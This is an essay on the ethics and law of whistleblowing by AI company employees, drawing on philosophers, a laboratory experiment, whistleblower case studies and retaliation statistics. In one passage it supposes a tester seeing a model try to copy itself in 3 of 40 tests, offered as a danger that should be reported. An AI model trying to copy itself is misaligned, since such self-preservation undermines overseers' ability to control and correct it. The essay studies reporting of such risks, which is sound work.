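In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organization about "neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest." On her account, they dissent, breach loyalty and accuse someone all at once, and each act creates its own demands. Because whistleblowers dissent, they should make sure that their facts are accurate and that the threat is serious. Because they breach loyalty to their colleagues, they should first look for a way to solve the problem internally. Because they accuse particular people, they should treat those people fairly and examine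 their own motives.

An employee may have good evidence for one part of her message and poor evidence for another. A tester might have logs showing that a model is dangerous but only a rumor that her manager hid them. She should report the logs and leave out the rumor. The engineer who misread the slide accused her company of breaking its framework, when she could have written that the slide showed a score of 62 percent, that the framework set a limit of 50, and that she did not know how to reconcile them. That would have been true, and the attorney general would still have known what to ask.

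Bok also wants the threat to be present or imminent. She thinks a distant risk isn't urgent enough to justify an alarm, or closely enough connected to particular people to justify accusing them. She would exclude potential problems in a system still being designed. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were worried about designs still under development, so their concern might not have qualified.

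This seems right about accusations but too strict about warnings. It is unfair to blame engineers for harm from something they haven't built. But an early warning is more useful, because a company can change a design much more cheaply before it has spent heavily on training the model. The warning should go to someone who can check it, and it shouldn't accuse anyone.

Ronald Duska rejects Bok's concern about loyalty. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he argues that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to, so whistleblowing presents no real moral conflict. He has a point about companies, which will usually dismiss a loyal employee when doing so is profitable. But even if an AI researcher owes her company nothing, she owes accuracy and a fair hearing to the colleagues who have trusted her, some of whom may lose their jobs or reputations because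 of what she says.

### Reporting as an ordinary duty

De George, Davis and Bok mostly imagine one person breaking with her organization. Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think whistleblowing becomes a duty when it is part of how an institution holds itself accountable. Jing explains that, on their view, the roles in an organization depend on one another, so wrongdoing by one person threatens the whole, and a colleague who reports it helps the organization correct itself.

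If reporting is a normal part of an employee's job, she only needs a reason to think that somebody responsible should look at the problem. A tester who sees a model try to copy itself in 3 of 40 tests should report it that afternoon, even if she suspects a bug. She doesn't need documents that would convince an impartial observer, because she is only asking someone to investigate.

Jing objects that the theory relies on organizations that are already transparent and work well. If managers suppress every report, an employee can't help the company correct itself by writing another. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy who have more power to stop a wrong are more responsible for it. If a junior tester and a head of safety saw the same log, the head of safety would bear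 more responsibility because they could delay the release with an email.

Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) partly answer Jing. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, they distinguish the view that whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of conscience from their own view that it is an ordinary duty, and suggest using the two together. An employee could report routinely as long as this works, and meet the stricter conditions for whistleblowing as a last resort only if it fails.

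Their theory has another problem when applied to AI companies. An organization can correct itself only by reference to some standard, and a company's own standard might be to release products quickly. By that standard, a lawful but dangerous release would not be a failure. The employee would need another standard, such as the company's public promises or the interests of the people it endangers.

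### Justified, excusable and protected

People who argue about whether a whistleblower was right are often asking different questions. A disclosure is justified if it was permissible, all things considered, and excusable if it was wrong but the employee doesn't deserve blame for it. Whether the law should protect it is a question about what the employer may do to her.

Philosophers who judge an act by the facts would say that the web developer who misread the slide had a good excuse for her letter but no justification, because it caused her company trouble over a danger that didn't exist. Philosophers who judge an act by the evidence available at the time would say that the letter was justified. Both groups agree that she doesn't deserve blame, so a legislature can protect her without deciding which of them is correct.

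An employee might post secret test results online to impress his friends and, by luck, alert officials to a real danger. He deserves neither credit nor protection, because he never considered whether the post would do any good, and next time he might publish instructions for making a weapon. By contrast, a resentful employee who has checked her facts can be fully justified in reporting them to an official.

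The law may also have good reasons to protect a disclosure that was morally mistaken. Suppose a covered employee in California sends alarming test results to the attorney general without asking her managers, who had decided that morning to cancel the release. She should have asked, since it would have taken five minutes and spared her colleagues an investigation. SB 53 protects her anyway if she had reasonable cause for her belief, because it doesn't require her to tell the company first.

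The law should probably protect some disclosures that are morally flawed. If it protected only faultless ones, the company's lawyers could argue that the employee should have waited another day, consulted one more colleague or softened her tone. An employee with an accurate and urgent warning couldn't predict how a court would rule. Protection also gives her very little beyond her job and her pay, and her colleagues can still tell her they think she behaved badly.

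### Duties without legal protection

An employee can also have a moral duty to speak where the law lets her employer punish her for it. If her company's model is very good at helping people bomb a crowded station, for example, SB 53 doesn't protect her warning, because conventional explosives aren't on its list. But the legislature wrote that list to decide which retaliation to forbid, and the people in the station are in the same danger whether or not the law protects her.

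In *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, Boot bases the duty to blow the whistle on the idea that wrongdoing creates an obligation to remedy it, though other moral reasons, such as avoiding harm to other people, can outweigh that obligation. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (2022), Boot asks whether the personal risks make whistleblowing supererogatory, meaning good but beyond the call of duty. Whistleblowers may be demoted, bullied, fired or even imprisoned, and it seems harsh to demand that anyone accept this.

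The distinction between justification and excuse applies to silence as well as speech. Suppose two employees know about the explosives results. One has millions of dollars in savings, while the other supports three children and will have to leave the country if she loses her job. They may both have a duty to warn someone, but the second has a much better excuse for keeping quiet. Calling disclosure supererogatory for both would free the first from blame too easily.

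If this is right, legal protection affects what employees owe to other people as well as what employers may do. When a statute makes it safe to warn an official, employees lose their best excuse for staying silent. Boot suggests something similar about governments. He thinks they should let their employees dissent internally without suffering for it, and that they could pass comprehensive protection laws. An employer that punishes people for honest warnings is partly responsible when the next employee says nothing.

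How much an employee stands to lose by speaking also depends on how she does it. The employee with three children might reasonably refuse to give her name to a newspaper, but she could send an anonymous report to an attorney general's portal from her own phone. She would need to believe only that the danger is serious and that an official could look into it, and it's hard to see what would excuse her from sending the report.

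## Whether broad standards bring false alarms and narrow ones silence

The employee with three children could report the explosives results anonymously from her phone. She may decide not to if the law would do little to protect her should her company work out who sent the report. If she does send it, the official may not act on it after already reading many weak reports that week.

Supporters of narrow protection predict that a broad standard will bring officials more weak reports than they can handle, including some from poor performers who want to be harder to fire. Supporters of broad protection predict that a narrow standard will silence employees who have sound warnings but aren't sure they qualify for protection. Both could be right, since a broader standard could bring in more true reports and more false ones. A legislature would then have to decide how many more false reports to accept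 for each additional true one.

### A laboratory test

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran an experiment with 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. They sorted the students into new groups of four for each of 30 rounds. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander, and a round went like this:

1. The employer decides whether to break a fictitious law, which earns the employer 50 points and harms the bystander.
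2. The employee, who knows what the employer did, decides whether to report it.
3. The prosecutor sees the report but not what the employer did, and decides whether to pay for an investigation, which always reveals the truth.
4. The employer decides whether to fire the employee, unless the employee has protection.

About half the employees were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire, so the employer would gain by firing them. If reporting meant they could not be fired, these employees had a reason to report an innocent employer.

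Mechtenberg and colleagues first worked out mathematically what employees, employers and prosecutors should do, assuming that employees dislike leaving misbehavior undetected and employers dislike keeping a whistleblower. In their model, prosecutors investigate every report. Protection leads unproductive employees to report whether or not anything is wrong, but it also exposes more misbehavior and deters some employers from misbehaving.

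They then compared four rules. In the two columns on reporting, the first figure is for unproductive employees and the second for productive ones.

| When the employee gets protection | Reported real misbehavior | Reported an innocent employer | Share of reports that were true | Share of reports investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76%, 64% | 23%, 14% | 71% | 93% |
| After any report | 97%, 89% | 81%, 38% | 58% | 65% |
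| After a report that leads to an investigation | 90%, 81% | 72%, 27% | 54% | 79% |
| After an investigation that finds misbehavior | 92%, 80% | 19%, 5% | 76% | 79% |

Both predictions about reporting came true. Without protection, roughly a quarter of unproductive employees and a third of productive ones kept quiet about real misbehavior. The productive ones had good reason to be afraid, since employers fired 30 percent of those who reported and only 1 percent of those who didn't, even though the replacement was worse at the job. Protecting every report ended most of the silence but greatly increased the number of false reports.

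When any report brought protection, the prosecutors unexpectedly investigated a smaller share of reports, 65 percent instead of 93 percent. Employees reported more misbehavior, but the share that went undetected rose from 29 to 38 percent, and employers did not behave any better. If the prosecutors had kept investigating 93 percent of reports, they would have caught nearly nine in ten guilty employers.

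Their caution made some sense given how the experiment paid them. A prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one. By the earlier formula for when a warning is worth giving, *C* / (*B* + *C*), a prosecutor could expect to gain from investigating only if the report was more than two-thirds likely to be true. Reports were 71 percent likely to be true without protection but only 58 percent likely with it, which is below that threshold. But catching a guilty employer also spared the bystander 20 points of harm. Adding that to *B* lowers the threshold to 40 percent, so the reports were still well worth investigating for the group as a whole.

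When protection depended on finding misbehavior, reports were more reliable than with no protection, yet prosecutors investigated fewer of them, so false reports don't fully explain their caution either. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate the reliability of reports from people who gain protection by making them. If officials do the same, some of the benefit of a whistleblower law will depend on persuading them to take protected reports seriously.

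In a variation, the experimenters made the replacement no better than an unproductive employee, so employers had less reason to fire anyone. Protection raised the reporting of real misbehavior from about half of employees to more than 90 percent. False reports rose from around 5 percent to between 48 and 61 percent. Prosecutors again investigated only 65 percent of reports, but this time there was some deterrence, with employers of unproductive employees misbehaving in 32 percent of rounds instead of 50 percent.

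### Protecting beliefs or protecting facts

*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, drew a bolder conclusion. It favored a "fact-based" rule, which requires proven misbehavior, over a "belief-based" rule, which protects any report, because employees made far fewer false reports under the fact-based rule. It compared the fact-based rule to the law in Germany and France, and the belief-based rule to American law, where a reasonable belief is enough. Prosecutors also made fewer mistakes under the fact-based rule. They missed misbehavior or investigated an innocent employer in 23 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent under the belief-based rule.

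The 2020 version drops both labels and no longer recommends the fact-based rule. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that a real investigation doesn't reveal the truth immediately. They cite a German geriatric nurse who reported her employer truthfully and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal, so she had to take her case to the European Court of Human Rights.

The 2017 paper already showed that the fact-based rule did worse when investigations were unreliable. In a treatment where investigations missed misbehavior 30 percent of the time, prosecutors' mistakes under that rule rose from 23 to 31 percent, the same as with no protection. Employers also no longer behaved significantly better than under the belief-based rule. An investigation into a catastrophic AI risk would probably be much less reliable than those in the experiment. No investigator could confirm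 the biologist's estimate of a 1-in-200 chance of mass deaths, so a fact-based rule might protect her only after the attack she had warned about.

### How far the experiment applies to AI

Employees in the experiment always knew whether the employer had broken the law, so every false report was a lie. In an AI company, most false alarms would probably be honest mistakes, like the engineer's misreading of the slide. The experimenters also assumed that every report looked reasonable to the prosecutor, so they compared protecting all plausible reports with protecting none or only proven ones. They did not test whether a good-faith standard produces more false alarms than a reasonable-belief standard, or whether the danger standard produces more than the violation standard.

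The experiment also made lying unusually attractive. Employees lost nothing by making a false report and could not be dismissed afterwards, whereas a real employer can still fire a whistleblower for poor work if it can prove that this was the reason. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer unfounded claims outside the laboratory, because real employees have to think about their colleagues and their next job.

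The experiment also favored broad protection because employers misbehaved in roughly 40 to 55 percent of rounds, so more than half of all reports were true even when many were false. Serious dangers at AI companies are presumably much rarer. If only 5 percent of employers misbehaved and employees reported at the same rates as in the experiment, about 17 percent of reports would be true without protection, but only 8 percent if every report brought protection. A prosecutor would learn very little from a report with an 8 percent chance of being true, because any employer would already have a 5 percent chance of being guilty.

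This is the experiment's strongest support for the fear of false alarms. But it depends on how often students with nothing to lose lied, and an official could still want to follow up a report with an 8 percent chance of being true if it concerned thousands of deaths. It is also a good reason to let officials see the employee's evidence. The prosecutors in the experiment knew only that someone had filed a report, while the attorney general could read the biological-weapon tester's results and ask her how she got them.

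### Thirty whistleblowers

People who stay silent are much harder to count outside a laboratory. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied people who had spoken up. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers usually spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

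At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and up to three more may have (57 to 67 percent). Employers unjustly fired 20 to 30 percent of the whistleblowers, and at least four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation was clearly a deterrent for 13, 12 doubted that anyone would act, and 14 faced social pressure to keep quiet. These three counts are minimums because the sources often lacked this information. Fear of retaliation could have been a deterrent for anywhere from 43 to 83 percent.

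All 30 people spoke anyway, so these numbers can't show how many others stayed silent out of fear. Two companies might each have 100 employees who know about a danger, with 90 reporting it at one and only 5 at the other. A researcher who interviewed only the people who reported might find that about half had been afraid at each company. She couldn't tell from those interviews that 10 people had kept quiet at the first company and 95 at the second.

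Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by recording what they could about colleagues who had kept quiet, but the information was too sparse to publish. They also acknowledge that famous cases may be unusual. Their retaliation rate may be higher than the rate for ordinary whistleblowers, because dramatic retaliation can make a case famous, or lower, if publicity made some employers more careful.

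At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, so the sample offers little evidence about employees who are unsure what they have seen. They are the employees whose protection depends most on how courts define reasonable belief. At least 26 of the whistleblowers had moral motives, but at least 10 also seem to have acted partly out of a grudge. A law that required a pure motive could have put a third of them at risk.

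Beri and Baker report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Critics say the team that sifts the tips is badly understaffed, with only 30 to 50 people. But the SEC still pursues enough good tips to collect large penalties, so a reporting system can work even when it receives many weak reports. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as officials don't punish companies because of them.

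The SEC is only a loose comparison for an AI office. It offers money, so its numbers don't show how many tips protection alone would bring in. The tips that earned nothing weren't necessarily false, since the SEC pays an award only if it succeeds in imposing a penalty. It also covers a much larger industry, so an AI office would probably get far fewer reports, but each one might need an expert in biology or computer security to judge it.

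### How often retaliation claims fail

Official statistics on whistleblowers mostly count retaliation claims, which employees file after an employer has punished them. An employee can lose such a claim even if her original report was true, because she missed a deadline, worked for a company the law doesn't cover or couldn't prove that her employer fired her for reporting.

Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections. Supporters had called the act one of the strongest whistleblower laws in the world. Complaints went first to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which resolved 361 and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6 percent. Employees won 6 of 93 appeals to administrative law judges.

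Most of these employees lost on legal requirements before anyone decided whether the employer had punished them for speaking. OSHA rejected about two-thirds of cases for this reason. One-third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the act's 90-day deadline. Under a strict test that the Labor Department abandoned in 2011, judges also refused to protect people who had reported fraud in general terms rather than fraud against investors. In the very few cases where judges decided why the employer had acted, employees won 55.6 percent of the time.

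The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set the same 90-day filing deadline. For Sarbanes-Oxley, Moberly recommended at least 180 days. A broad definition of what employees may report would not have helped those who filed too late.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims* reports that the Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and rejected 1,066 by the end of June 2010. Worker advocates blamed the department, while companies' lawyers said the complaints were weak. Either explanation could account for a win rate of about 2 percent, and the rate doesn't show how many employees lost because their beliefs were unreasonable.

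Win rates also leave out settlements. In 2014, OSHA made determinations in 3,271 cases under all the whistleblower laws it handles, according to Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws*. It found merit in 64, and another 746 were settled, so about a quarter of employees got a favorable finding or a settlement. Some of those settlements were probably generous, while others probably just cost the company less than a lawyer, so they don't show how many claims were valid.

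### Railroads, aviation and nuclear power

Safety-critical industries are a better comparison for AI than securities fraud, because their employees often report hazards before anyone has been hurt. If laws protecting safety reports led to a very large number of retaliation claims, those claims should appear in the Labor Department's figures for these industries. OSHA lists how many cases it completed under each law each fiscal year.

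| Law | Cases completed, 2018 | Cases completed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | 316 | 177 |
| Aviation safety law (AIR21) | 92 | 66 |
| Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear workers) | 43 | 16 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 163 | 114 |
| All whistleblower laws | 2,924 | 3,649 |

The railroad law has one of the broader standards in the United States, yet it accounted for only 177 completed cases in 2023, down 44 percent in five years. Nuclear workers accounted for 16. Frontier AI companies employ far fewer people than American railroads and airlines, so their staff seem unlikely to file many retaliation claims.

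The numbers are much weaker evidence about false alarms. They leave out safety reports that led to no dispute, and there could be many of these. They also include every kind of complaint under each law, not only warnings about hazards. A low number could mean that employers rarely retaliate, or that employees are too afraid to report or have given up on OSHA. Nuclear and aviation workers also have detailed safety rules that help them write well-founded reports, and AI testers mostly lack such rules.

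Even a modest number of AI claims could strain the people who investigate them. OSHA's budget request for fiscal 2026 planned for 114 whistleblower staff to complete 2,574 cases, or about 23 each, according to Ogletree Deakins. A proposal for the following year would leave OSHA with 76 staff, who would handle only claims under the main workplace safety law, JD Supra reports. Other investigators would have to take the remaining claims and learn enough about AI to tell a reasonable fear from a careless one.

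### Evidence from the AI industry

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to assess 27 ways of reducing AI risks. The risks included attacks with biological and other weapons, disruption of critical services, harm to democracy, and discrimination. Between 66 and 75 percent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that whistleblower protections would be effective, and 99 percent thought them technically feasible.

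This is encouraging for supporters of whistleblower protection, but it doesn't help a legislature choose a standard. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts about policies that let people report "concerns" safely, but not whether those concerns had to involve lawbreaking or a danger of a certain size. They also had the experts assume that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, which sets aside the worry that officials may be unable to act on a warning. Only 7.9 percent of the experts worked in industry, so the survey can't show whether AI employees know their rights or would use them.

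To find that out, researchers would have to survey employees. A good survey would describe a specific case, such as the candid company that releases a biologically dangerous model, and ask each person whether the law would protect a report and whether they would make one. Comparing the answers would show how many people keep quiet because they misunderstand the law and how many because they don't trust it. The answers about the law would be easy to check, but people don't reliably predict whether they would report.

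Counts of AI reports will be hard to interpret. If the California attorney general's first summary, due in 2027, lists 12 reports, supporters of SB 53 could say that the law is working without prompting too many reports, and critics could say that its high threshold has deterred other employees from reporting. The count would be much easier to interpret if the attorney general also said how many reports deserved a closer look and how many did not qualify because the feared harm was too small.

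### The missing comparison

To compare the four standards properly, a researcher would need similar employees with similar evidence working under different rules, and would need to know which warnings were correct and how many people said nothing. None of the studies above has all of this. The Hamburg experiment comes closest because it counts both lies and silence, but its employees were never uncertain.

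A new experiment could test how each standard affects reporting. Each employee would see a test result that is right only 70 percent of the time and decide whether to report a possible danger. One group would get protection only if the company had broken a rule, another only if the possible harm was very large, a third for any serious danger, and a fourth for any concern raised in good faith. Some employees could pay a small fee to check the result first, which would show whether the good-faith rule makes people careless. Prosecutors would see the evidence as well as the report.

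Changes in existing laws could provide evidence from real workplaces. New York adopted the danger standard in 2022. Researchers could compare the share of reports to state agencies that officials later confirmed before and after the change, and do the same for a state whose law stayed the same. Britain stopped requiring good faith in 2013, which offers a similar test of whether employees with bad motives bring more false claims. But most of the people in such a study would be nurses, engineers and factory workers, and the dangers they report are usually easier to confirm than an AI catastrophe.
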